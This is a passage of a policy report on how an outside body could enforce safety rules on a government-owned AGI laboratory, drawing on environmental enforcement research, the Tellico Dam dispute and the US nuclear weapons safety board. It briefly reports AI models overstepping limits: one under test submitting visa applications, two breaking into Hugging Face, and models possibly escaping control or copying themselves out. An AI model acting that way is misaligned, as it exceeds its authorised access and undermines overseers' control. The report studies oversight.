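# Institutional designs for enforcing safety rules on a state-owned AGI laboratory

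## What a state-owned AGI laboratory would be and what enforcing rules on it requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match humans across nearly all cognitive work. Some writers set the bar a little higher. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), for example, uses the term for systems that compete with humans in every cognitive domain. A state-owned AGI laboratory is a laboratory developing AGI that a government owns or directly controls. The definition includes laboratories that have not yet built AGI, because most safety rules would have to bind them well before they succeeded.

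A state-owned AGI laboratory would need safety rules and an enforcer, meaning a body outside the laboratory's management that can detect breaches of the rules and make someone answer for them. The state can enforce rules on a private laboratory, but when it owns the laboratory, the same government writes the rules, runs the laboratory and, unless it sets up a separate enforcer, judges whether the laboratory has complied. When the department that runs a facility also sets and enforces its safety rules, this is called self-regulation. This is worrying because governments punish public bodies less than firms for breaking safety law. The candidates for an outside enforcer are an independent regulator with inspection powers, inspectors general (officials inside a department who audit and investigate it and also report to the legislature), legislative committees whose members may see secrets, the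 courts, and inspectors from an international body.

As of December 2026, the United States has no publicly acknowledged laboratory of this kind. Private companies build the leading American models. But proposals for the government to fund, part-own or seize an AGI laboratory now come from several political camps, and they would create rather different institutions.

### Three forms of state laboratory

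Civil servants could run the laboratory, as they run the US Naval Research Laboratory. The government would own the buildings and computers and employ the researchers, and an agency head could give them orders directly. Staffing would probably be the main difficulty, because AI companies pay more.

Most US national laboratories, including Los Alamos, are contractor-operated. The government owns the site and equipment, chooses the work and pays for it, while a company, university or consortium employs the staff and runs the laboratory. An enforcer therefore faces two responsible parties, and each can blame the other. But the supervising department can cut a contractor's fee or give the contract to someone else, and it has no equivalent way to discipline itself.

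The state could also nationalise an existing company, along with its researchers, models and data centres. The company might keep its board and chief executive, who would answer to the government as shareholder. If the government bought only a small stake and had no say in management, the laboratory would still be private.

A government could achieve much the same result without buying anything. The US Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense" and control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government project could use these powers to monopolise the computing hardware needed for large training runs, effectively banning frontier training anywhere else. It is contested whether the powers extend that far, especially without approval from Congress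 or the courts.

Any of these laboratories might work as a compartmented programme, meaning secret work open only to people individually admitted to it, whatever their general clearance. Even an inspector with a top-secret clearance would need to be admitted, and the people who decide on admission may be the people whose work the inspector wants to see.

### The argument over nationalisation

The best-known official proposal came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its annual report urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea to the other commissioners, told Axios that the work would have to run on "contract vehicles with AI companies", just as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had relied on contracts with industry. That could mean a contractor-operated laboratory or ordinary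 purchasing from companies that stay private, and the commission left the details to the executive branch. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken conceded that there were risks along the way but said he would still rather see the capability in the hands of the US government than in China's. This argument for getting AGI first leaves open who would police the project.

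By 2026, politicians on both the left and the right were discussing public ownership of AI companies. In June, President Trump said that the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large ones. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans for giving the government shares in private firms after years of calling Democrats socialists.

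Adam Thierer makes the opposing case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing. He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting firms try many of them, whereas a government owner has to decide in advance which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also fears for free speech, and would prefer broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulation. Choosing regulation over ownership also affects safety, whatever one's view of markets, because a regulator is separate from a private company in a way that it may not be from another arm of its own government.

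The journalist Spencer Ackerman took the other side in the autumn. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction held by a few oligarchs. It argues that the industry cannot police itself, citing a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting. Ackerman reads the bill as letting regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. Some readers took the column as a call for a bailout, and Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. Ackerman calls the matter "a sovereignty question" and names the Defense Production Act as the legal tool.

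The legal argument looks weak because the powers Hastings-Woodhouse describes concern contracts and supplies, and the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. The political argument is stronger. Distrust of the current owners is a reason to replace them, but replacing them does not provide anyone to oversee the new owner.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four scenarios, including a US national project and light regulation of private firms. They rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation but low under a national project, because the government could put safeguards in place centrally and limit the spread of dangerous models. They rate the risk of losing control of the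 AI as high in both cases, and the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as medium under light regulation and high under a national project. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that state ownership might restrict who can get hold of the model without making the model more likely to do what its makers intend. Even where the state can impose safeguards on its own laboratory, they help only if something obliges the state to impose them.

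The US government already runs a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, but it is not an AGI laboratory. The White House announced the mission in November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an effort under the Energy Department to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. According to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), it brings together the national laboratories, industry and universities, and is building a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. Its stated purposes are energy, scientific discovery and national security, and do not include building a system that matches humans across cognitive work. Still, a government that wanted an AGI laboratory could find much of what it needed in the Energy Department, which has large computers, guarded sites and long experience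 of running secret work through contractors.

### What the safety rules might require

No settled rulebook exists for such a laboratory, but published proposals and AI companies' own policies give a fair idea of what one would contain. The central document would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the laboratory wants its researchers to use a new model for writing code on internal networks. In its safety case, it might argue that the model could not copy itself outside the laboratory, citing tests in which the model tried and failed, a description of the network controls, and the results of a hired team's attempts to get around them. If the laboratory cannot make this argument, it may not use the model for that purpose, even if nobody has shown the model to be dangerous.

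Someone must demand a safety case at a particular time, and checkpoints set that time. A checkpoint is a point in a model's development that the laboratory may not pass without approval, such as the start of a larger training run or the model's first access to the internet. Hastings-Woodhouse, whose paper is a design for a US government project, argues that checkpoints must come early because a model can do harm during training or while only the laboratory's own staff are using it. Someone may steal it, its developers may misuse it, or it may escape their control. A rule that takes effect only at public release would come too late to prevent such harm.

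Hastings-Woodhouse proposes three triggers for reporting: a regular date such as the end of each quarter, a set increase in effective compute (the computation that goes into a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms), and the appearance of any capability on a predefined list. The size of the compute increase affects how often a laboratory tests its models. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, in 2025 OpenAI's policy was to test at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, these policies would produce six, three and two rounds of tests respectively. The thresholds for reporting should also be well below those for stopping, so that whoever receives the reports has time to act.

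Security rules would protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that a company may be unable to keep weights from a determined foreign state without government help. This is one of the better arguments for a state laboratory, but the laboratory's managers would also use it to keep inspectors out.

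An outside body learns from incident reports that something has already gone wrong. Such reports might describe cases like one from October 2026, covered in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). An Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and a White House task force responded by telling AI companies to report rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately.

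### Checks on private laboratories, and which of them would lapse

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over private AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, access and evaluate their models, order corrective measures, and impose fines. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, traces these powers to Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the EU's AI Act and adds that the Commission has opened channels for public complaints and whistleblowers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement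 of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

American checks on AI companies rely on voluntary commitments. A June 2026 order invited companies to show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies early, but gave the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments are voluntary, and "super intelligence" is simply the administration's term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors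 by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon's *Article 2*). Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* states that this exclusion holds for public and private entities alike. A European state laboratory that sold a chatbot to the public would therefore be subject to the Act for the chatbot, but one that worked only for a defence ministry would not. The line between these cases is blurred, partly because national security is hard to distinguish from ordinary public security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* examines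 this problem.

The Act may never apply to an American state laboratory. It covers foreign providers when they supply the European market or when someone in the EU uses their systems' output, and a secret laboratory might meet neither condition. If it had no European customers, the threat of losing them would not pressure it to comply.

The White House commitments would fare worse. A laboratory of civil servants has no company to sign them and no independent board committee to review compliance. A nationalised company could keep its signature, but the government would then be both making the promise and receiving it. The new channel for reporting incidents would have the same problem. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build it for the White House task force. If the Defense Department owned the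 laboratory, one part of the department would report incidents to a system built by another, and a check on private firms would become self-regulation. A government could restore outside audits by statute or by contract, but only if it chose to.

### Five questions for any enforcer

Formal independence is a poor guide to what an enforcer can do. Five questions get closer.

1. Can it get in, and can it understand what it sees? Getting in takes inspection power, a legal right to enter a site, see records and question staff without the operator's consent, and in a compartmented programme it takes admission to the compartment as well. Understanding takes people. The EU's model evaluation unit began the enforcement period with 36 staff, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported. In July, shortly before the new powers took effect, two OpenAI models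 broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

2. Who appoints, funds and dismisses it? A president who wants AGI quickly may also choose the people who could slow it down. Removal protection, a legal limit on the power to dismiss an official, helps with sackings but not with budgets. Nor does it help with empty seats, which can leave a board short of its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to take formal action.

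3. What can it order? The weakest power is the recommendation, formal advice that the operator must answer but may reject. A stop order is a binding instruction to halt an activity until the operator meets certain conditions. Licensing reverses the starting point, because it forbids the activity until an outside body approves it. An enforcer with only a stop order has to notice the danger first, whereas under licensing the laboratory has to come and ask.

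4. How fast can it act? A new capability can appear without warning in the middle of a training run. An enforcer that needs a year to investigate may write an excellent account of what went wrong with a model that the laboratory has long since replaced.

5. Who can undo its decision? A minister might overrule a stop order, a president might grant an exemption in the name of national security, and a legislature might change the law. Some such power probably has to exist, since an enforcer can be wrong too. What matters is who holds it, whether they must give reasons in writing, and whether anyone outside the laboratory's own chain of command ever finds out.

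## Why governments seldom punish their own facilities

An enforcer with strong legal powers may still decline to use them, and American regulators have often been more lenient with public facilities than with private ones. The best evidence comes from environmental law, where the same rules apply to thousands of public and private facilities that do similar work. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro proposed a theory of why ownership should matter and tested it on more than 8,000 facilities.

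### The choice to punish or tolerate

Suppose a town and a company each own a power station, and both need the same filter, at the same price, to meet a pollution limit. The company can pass the cost on to its customers if its competitors have to buy filters too, or it can ask its price regulator to allow an increase. The town's manager needs approval for higher charges or a bigger budget from elected officials, who answer to voters. Complying therefore takes more political effort for the town's manager than for the company.

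A public manager also loses less than a private one by breaking the rule. A company that pollutes can lose customers and investors, and these losses sometimes exceed the fine. A public utility has no share price and seldom has rivals that could take its customers. Konisky and Teodoro assume that a given fine would hurt both owners equally, so their argument depends on regulators fining public bodies less often and on public bodies escaping more of the fines they do get, not on those fines being smaller.

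The assumption that a fine hurts a public facility as much as a private one is probably too generous when a national government fines itself. A federal fine on a town takes money from the town, although the people who ultimately pay are the ones the regulator is meant to protect. But a federal fine on a federal laboratory moves money from one government account to another, and Congress can make up the difference in the next budget.

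The threat of closure is also weak. Regulators can threaten to shut a company that keeps breaking the law because another company will usually take its place, but most public bodies have no replacement. Konisky and Teodoro give the example of the US Navy, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly shut down for polluting.

Public bodies can also ask friendly legislators for an exemption, and earlier research suggests that they win more often than firms do, both in legislatures and in court. Regulators know this when they decide whether to start a case. Regulators may also depend on the public body for some service, or regard its managers as fellow public servants.

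Konisky and Teodoro describe the regulator's decision in words, but it reduces to a short inequality. Call the harm from letting a breach go T, the cost of imposing a penalty C, and the chance that a court or legislature overturns the penalty p. If someone does overturn it, the regulator has spent C and still has an unpunished breach, so it bears T as well. It should therefore penalise only when

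T > C + pT

In an invented example, a firm and an agency commit the same breach, which does 10 units of harm in each case, so T = 10. For the firm, C = 3 and p = 0.1, so penalising costs 3 + (0.1 × 10) = 4. This is less than 10, so the regulator penalises the firm. For the agency, C = 6 and p = 0.5, so penalising costs 6 + (0.5 × 10) = 11. This is more than 10, so the regulator does not penalise the agency.

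Rearranging the inequality gives T > C/(1 − p), so acting is worthwhile for the regulator only when the harm exceeds C/(1 − p). With these numbers, that threshold is about 3.3 for the firm and 12 for the agency. The agency therefore escapes punishment for moderate breaches but can still expect it for grave ones, unless p is so close to 1 that almost no breach reaches the threshold.

### Evidence from power plants, hospitals and waterworks

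Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory on EPA records. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 346 of the plants and 186 of the hospitals. They chose power plants and hospitals because public and private ones work in much the same way, unlike a town incinerator and a company's aluminium smelter. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. About 89% of these utilities were public. They compared public with private facilities, adjusting for factors such as size, past violations, state, year, and the income and poverty of the surrounding county.

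The study counted two kinds of air violation. General noncompliance is any failure to meet the rules, including procedural ones. High-priority violations are failures, often persistent, to meet core obligations such as pollution limits. A water utility commits a health violation if its water contains too much of a contaminant or it skips a required treatment. It commits a monitoring violation if it fails to take samples, analyse them properly or report the results.

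| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| General noncompliance (air) | 9% more likely | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| High-priority violation (air) | 20% more likely | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Health violations (water) | 14% more | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Monitoring violations (water) | 29% more | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Any punitive measure after a violation (air) | 1% less likely | No |
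| Fine after a violation (air) | 20% less likely | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Formal enforcement after a violation (water) | 3% less likely | No (p = 0.18) |

(In the last column, p has its usual statistical meaning: how often chance alone would produce a difference this large.)

Public ownership made only a small absolute difference to air violations. Just over 11% of the power plants and hospitals were in general noncompliance and just over 5% were high-priority violators, and public ownership added about one percentage point to each rate. The gap in monitoring violations was wider. Publicly owned water utilities had about 0.18 more per year, against an average of 0.69 per utility. Monitoring violations are also better evidence about management, because a utility can fail a health standard when its river is dirty, but its own staff decide whether to send in the samples. An enforcer at an AGI laboratory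 would depend heavily on the laboratory's own tests and incident reports, so it should probably worry most about the monitoring gap.

The evidence on punishment is weaker, because only the gap in fines is statistically significant. Regulators were about five percentage points less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that had broken the rules than a private one, which is the 20% in the table. But they were almost as likely to take some punitive step against it, which could be as mild as a notice of violation.

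Konisky and Teodoro argue that the 3% gap for water utilities still matters because their data cover nearly every utility of that size rather than a sample. That is fair as a description of those years, but the gap is weaker support for a general theory because chance could easily have produced it. The air data also leave out cases that regulators referred to the Justice Department, so they cannot show whether public bodies escape the most serious penalties.

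Most of the public facilities were also very different from a national laboratory. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities. The federal government owned only 15 power plants, 49 hospitals and 73 water utilities. When Konisky and Teodoro split the results by level of government, federal facilities still broke both laws more often than private ones, but the enforcement results were mixed. When they extended the air study to every type of facility in the EPA's federal reporting system, public facilities still had worse results, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. None of these facilities was secret, and the study depended on records that the EPA publishes.

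The reasons for the pattern are also uncertain. A public hospital might break the rules more often because it is short of money or takes patients whom other hospitals turn away, and controlling for county statistics only partly accounts for these differences. Konisky and Teodoro did not count how many penalties agencies overturned or ask regulators why they held back, and they call for case studies that would do so.

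### What happens when regulators do act

Regulators who spare government facilities from punishment may be giving up an effective deterrent. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises research by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson on 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act in six states between September 1997 and January 2016. Government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took enforcement action against them, while private facilities showed no significant change.

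Public managers seem to respond to enforcement even though they do not pay fines with their own money. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that non-financial and institutional forces may motivate them. These could include concern for their reputations and the displeasure of elected officials. Companies may respond to enforcement too, but a study of how each facility reacts to its own punishment would miss those that had already cleaned up after seeing a neighbour fined.

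Earnhart and Jacobson's results on how often regulators punish do not fully fit the theory. The government facilities were 1,346 municipal sewage works and 441 others, such as public hospitals and power plants. Regulators took action against the sewage works more often than against private facilities, but the sewage works also broke their discharge limits more often. The other government facilities broke their limits less often than private ones did and got less attention from regulators. They also describe the sewage works as much more diligent than private facilities about reporting, whereas Konisky and Teodoro found public water utilities worse at monitoring.

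Regulators therefore do not always favour public bodies. Perhaps a state regulator has little to fear from a town's sewage department and is gentler with bodies that have more powerful allies. Neither study tested this explanation directly. But if enforcement works on public managers, regulators who assume it is pointless are giving up a useful tool.

### Can government regulate itself?

Wilson and Rachal (1977) argued in *Can the government regulate itself?* that even an efficient and responsive agency may fail when its job is to change what another agency does. They thought this problem might matter more than red tape and inefficiency, the usual complaints about bureaucracies. In their view, as Konisky and Teodoro describe it, agencies draw autonomy from allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups. An agency that dislikes a rule can use those allies to seek an exemption with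 little effort and a good chance of success.

Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". They thought people who want more regulation might have to leave day-to-day operations in private hands. This is a problem for anyone who wants to nationalise AI companies to make them safer. It also gives people who distrust markets but want strict safety rules a reason to side with Adam Thierer against nationalisation.

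The remedies that Teodoro and Konisky (2015) list in *Environmental Regulation* for the gap between public and private compliance include privatisation, subsidies to help agencies comply, stronger political leadership inside the agencies, and different incentives for regulators. In Indiana University's announcement of the study, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned that privatisation could bring its own problems, including a loss of accountability.

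Durant (1981), in *EPA, TVA and Pollution Control*, reached a more hopeful conclusion after studying one long dispute. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is an electricity producer wholly owned by the US government. During the 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to make it obey rules on waste heat that warms rivers and on sulphur dioxide from its power plants. TVA complied fairly quickly on heat but held out for years on sulphur dioxide. Durant concluded that federal agencies "can be made distinctly vulnerable to public regulation" and that having one agency police another was a promising addition to the usual democratic controls. He added that resistance by the policed agency may do less damage than people commonly assume.

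The outcome of the air pollution dispute makes this less reassuring for a secret laboratory. Jolley (2000) reports in *Second-generation conflict in the Tennessee Valley* that citizens sued and that the dispute ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Complying cost TVA $760 million. Jolley agreed with Durant that government can regulate itself, but here the government had help from people outside it. People who live near a coal plant can see the smoke and find a lawyer, but those who live near a secret data centre have no way of knowing which model is training inside or whether it passed its last safety test.

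The Clean Air Act exempted old coal plants from newer requirements. In November 1999, the EPA sued seven private utilities, accusing them of modifying such plants without proper permits, but it issued an administrative order against the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. One possible reason is that federal courts settle disputes between opposing parties, and two arms of the same government may not count as opposing parties. *Interagency Litigation and Article III*, a Georgia Law Review article, finds "meaningful jurisdictional limits" on lawsuits between federal agencies. A federal enforcer might therefore be unable to take a federal laboratory to court, even where it could sue a private one for the same breach.

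### The Tellico Dam

TVA is also the best-known example of an agency that lost in court and still got its way. In 1967 it began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River, mainly to encourage development along the shore of a new reservoir, generate some electricity, and provide recreation and flood control. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), local people and conservation groups urged TVA without success to consider alternatives, then sued. A judge found that TVA had broken the National Environmental Policy Act and halted the project for about 21 months, until late 1973, when TVA produced an adequate statement of the dam's environmental effects.

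By then a fish expert, David Etnier, had discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. About four months after the discovery, Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which required every federal agency to ensure that its projects did not jeopardise a listed species' survival or destroy its critical habitat. The Interior Department listed the snail darter in October 1975 and then declared that part of the river its critical habitat. TVA maintained that the only alternative was to move the fish, and tried putting some in another river, but this did not satisfy the Interior Department.

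The dam's opponents sued again. The trial judge accepted that the reservoir would probably jeopardise the fish's existence, but refused to stop a project so close to completion. The appeals court reversed this decision. Celebrezze (1977), who wrote its opinion, noted that Tellico had now come before the court three times in five years. In June 1978 the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three that the nearly finished dam could not go ahead. An AGI laboratory might also argue that its project was too close to completion to stop if an enforcer tried to halt a training run in its last week.

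Throughout, TVA told the congressional appropriations committees, which propose how to spend public money, that the Act did not forbid completing the dam. Each time, the committees recommended funds for it and Congress approved them. TVA then argued in court that Congress had implicitly exempted the dam from the Act by paying for it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because legislators who vote for a budget are entitled to assume that agencies will spend the money lawfully, and because a committee's opinion in a report does not repeal a statute. The holding would matter for an AGI laboratory because its managers could cite every annual budget as evidence that Congress approved of what they were doing.

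In November 1978 Congress created a committee of officials that could grant exemptions from the Endangered Species Act. The committee refused to exempt the Tellico Dam because the project had so little to recommend it, according to *Endangered Species* (1979) by the League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group that opposed the dam. The dam's supporters in the House of Representatives then added a clause to a spending bill that exempted Tellico from the Act and from every other federal law. They added it by voice vote, without debate, and most members did not know about it, according to LCV's *Tellico Dam* (1979).

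The Senate voted 53 to 45 in July 1979 to remove the clause exempting the dam, but on 10 September it accepted the House's wording by 48 votes to 44. As LCV noted, the Carter administration opposed the exemption, but Carter signed the bill anyway. The U.S. Congress' *Energy and Water Development Appropriation Act, 1980* (1979) also provided about $2.4 billion for the operating expenses of atomic defence work, so a veto would have blocked that money as well as the dam. TVA opened the dam in November.

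The opponents had won in the appeals court, the Supreme Court and before the special committee. In the inequality above, p therefore has to account for the chance that a legislature will change the law after the courts have finished. The lawsuits did delay TVA for years, which is a penalty of a kind, and we cannot infer from one case how often agencies win exemptions. Still, the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, had concluded that Tellico's costs exceeded its benefits. If legislators would rescue a project like that, the managers of an AGI laboratory could reasonably hope for the same.

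### A single secret laboratory

Closure would be an even weaker threat against a state AGI laboratory than against a waterworks, because a government that had built the laboratory to stay ahead of a rival country would see closing it as conceding the race. Fining one water utility may also make hundreds of others take notice, but if there is only one laboratory, punishing it would not deter any others.

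An AGI laboratory's regulator would probably face a higher chance of being overruled. TVA needed majorities in both houses of Congress, whereas the head of a secret laboratory might need only a sympathetic president willing to cite national security. Farber (2026), in *"National Security" is Becoming a Punch Line*, complains that the phrase has already served as an excuse for emitting toxic substances, halting wind projects and threatening endangered whales. The committee that refused Tellico an exemption has recently overruled protections under the Endangered Species Act, according to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026).

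If the cost of penalising an agency stays at the invented figure of 6 but the chance of being overruled rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the harm at which the regulator should act rises from 12 to 60. Halving the cost of bringing a case, perhaps by hiring more staff, would lower that threshold only to 30, while cutting the chance of being overruled back to 0.5 would lower it to 12. An enforcer facing a well-connected laboratory should therefore care more about who can reverse its orders than about its budget.

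Secrecy weakens enforcement, but Konisky and Teodoro's theory leaves it out. They assume that the regulator knows about every breach, which is roughly reasonable for utilities that must test their water and publish the results. In a compartmented programme, the regulator might never hear of a breach, and even if it did, the public would not. Officials often act partly because they expect public anger if they don't. Without that pressure, they may tolerate a dangerous breach as if doing so had no consequences.

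Money should be less of an obstacle to compliance for a national AGI laboratory than for a town's water utility. A town has to persuade its residents to pay for new pipes, but a laboratory with a budget in the billions could afford plenty of safety testing and would have no customers complaining about their bills. If a safety test delayed a training run by a month, the managers would mind the delay far more than the expense, so subsidies for compliance would not help much.

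A breach at the laboratory could also do far more harm than a power plant could. Suppose the expected harm is 1,000 units. With C = 6 and p = 0.9, the expected loss is 906 if the regulator penalises the breach and 1,000 if it does not, so it should still act, even though it will probably lose. Regulators have occasionally ordered government bodies to stop dangerous work. But before an accident, the harm is only an estimate. The laboratory's managers would know more about the model than the regulator did, and they would have a strong incentive to understate the harm.

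A single laboratory would be easier to watch than 4,277 water utilities. An enforcer could keep inspectors there permanently, and Earnhart and Jacobson's results give some reason to think that the managers would respond to enforcement. If a contractor ran the site, it would also have its own money to lose from a fine. After a few years inside the same secret programme, however, permanent inspectors may come to think of the managers as colleagues and become reluctant to punish them.

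## The US nuclear weapons safety board, which can inspect but not order

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at the secret, hazardous, state-owned sites where the US Energy Department makes, repairs and dismantles nuclear weapons. Its staff can enter the sites, read classified documents and publish much of what they find, but they cannot fine anyone or halt any work. In a July 2026 report to Congress, the board wrote that the department had cooperated fully for most of the past three decades (DNFSB, 2026). By the time of the report, that cooperation had broken down, although the board's legal right of access had not changed.

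### Decades of self-regulation

During the Cold War, the Energy Department and its predecessor agencies both ran and regulated the weapons plants. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government shielded this work from independent oversight to maximise production, and workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm. The association describes Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington state, as the most contaminated nuclear waste site in the Western Hemisphere.

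By the late 1980s the Cold War was fading, and accidents at the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl power stations had frightened the public. According to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the accidents led legislators to ask whether the department could keep its own weapons plants safe. Revelations of reckless operations inside the weapons complex and complaints from workers and residents added to the pressure. Congress created the board in 1988 and placed it outside the department. GAO suggests that Congress may have chosen an outside board because it recognized that internal overseers might trade safety for output.

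But Congress left self-regulation in place. The board's statute still describes the Energy Secretary as "operator and regulator" of the plants, and the board's mission is to advise the Secretary in both roles. The government later considered requiring the plants to obtain licences from an outside regulator, as commercial reactors must, but rejected the idea.

### Five members and a right of entry

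The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. Under the law reprinted in DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, no more than three may belong to one party, and none may have a significant financial relationship with the department or its contractors. They serve five-year terms, and three make a quorum.

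About 110 staff work under them and cover roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors at five of the sites write weekly reports, and engineers write monthly reports on the other five. The board publishes all these reports on its website, so someone who lives near Los Alamos can read what the inspector saw there.

The Secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, staff and information the board considers necessary. The Secretary may withhold information only from a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need it for their duties. This inspection power is strong but has two weaknesses. The Secretary grants the clearances, and a contractor has to cooperate only as far as its contract requires or it agrees to. If a contractor ran an AGI laboratory, an enforcer with the same statute would need to make sure the contract provided for access.

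The law also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves, naval reactors, and the transport of nuclear explosives from the board's oversight. The board may still see information about the weapons when it needs to.

The board's only binding power over the Secretary is to demand reports, including classified ones. The statute sets no penalty if the Secretary fails to deliver them.

### How a recommendation becomes a result

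The board's main tool is the formal recommendation. It sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments. It then publishes the final version, leaving out anything classified, and the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing. If the Secretary rejects it, the board can reaffirm or revise it, and the Secretary must make a final decision and send the reasons to Congress. If the Secretary accepts it, the department has 90 days to produce a plan and a year to carry it out. Even without a rejection, these periods add up to 530 days, or about 17 months, and extensions can add three more months.

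When a threat is imminent or severe, the board follows a faster process, sending its recommendation directly to the president, who decides whether to accept it. The statute sets no deadline for this decision, and the work may continue in the meantime.

One recent recommendation concerned trucks carrying radioactive material around Los Alamos. The board found that the laboratory had not analysed certain accidents, such as a vehicle crashing off a steep cliff, and lacked adequate safety controls. In January 2024 it recommended that the department fix the laboratory's safety document and strengthen its own rules on moving such material within sites. The department accepted the recommendation and in October 2024 issued a plan with six deliverables. One of these, a report on the extent of the problem, was due on 7 April 2025 but reached the board on 15 September (DNFSB, 2025). The recommendation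 was still open at the end of that month, 20 months after the board issued it.

The department's own account, Department of Energy (2026), records that in January 2025 the board closed a 2019 recommendation about uncontrolled hazards at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The department had carried out its plan and then reviewed whether the changes worked. It rejected another 2019 recommendation, on tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the board responded by requiring a yearly report on safety improvements there. The rejection therefore did not end the board's oversight of the issue, at least while the department still sent the reports.

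It is hard to say how many accidents the board has prevented. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports a claim by the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of advocacy groups, that the board's recommendations have saved millions of dollars by preventing accidents and by giving the department grounds to change or cancel facilities. The coalition was campaigning to save the board at the time. A better sign of the board's influence is that the department kept accepting costly advice it was free to refuse. Secretaries usually preferred to avoid an argument, since rejecting a recommendation meant giving reasons in public to an expert body and several committees of Congress.

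### The first fight over access

In 2018 the department issued an order in which it claimed the right to decide what the board could see and treated drafts and internal deliberations as off limits. The board was poorly placed to object. Two outside assessments that year described its members as divided and on bad terms, and its staff engagement score had fallen to about 39 out of 100 in 2017.

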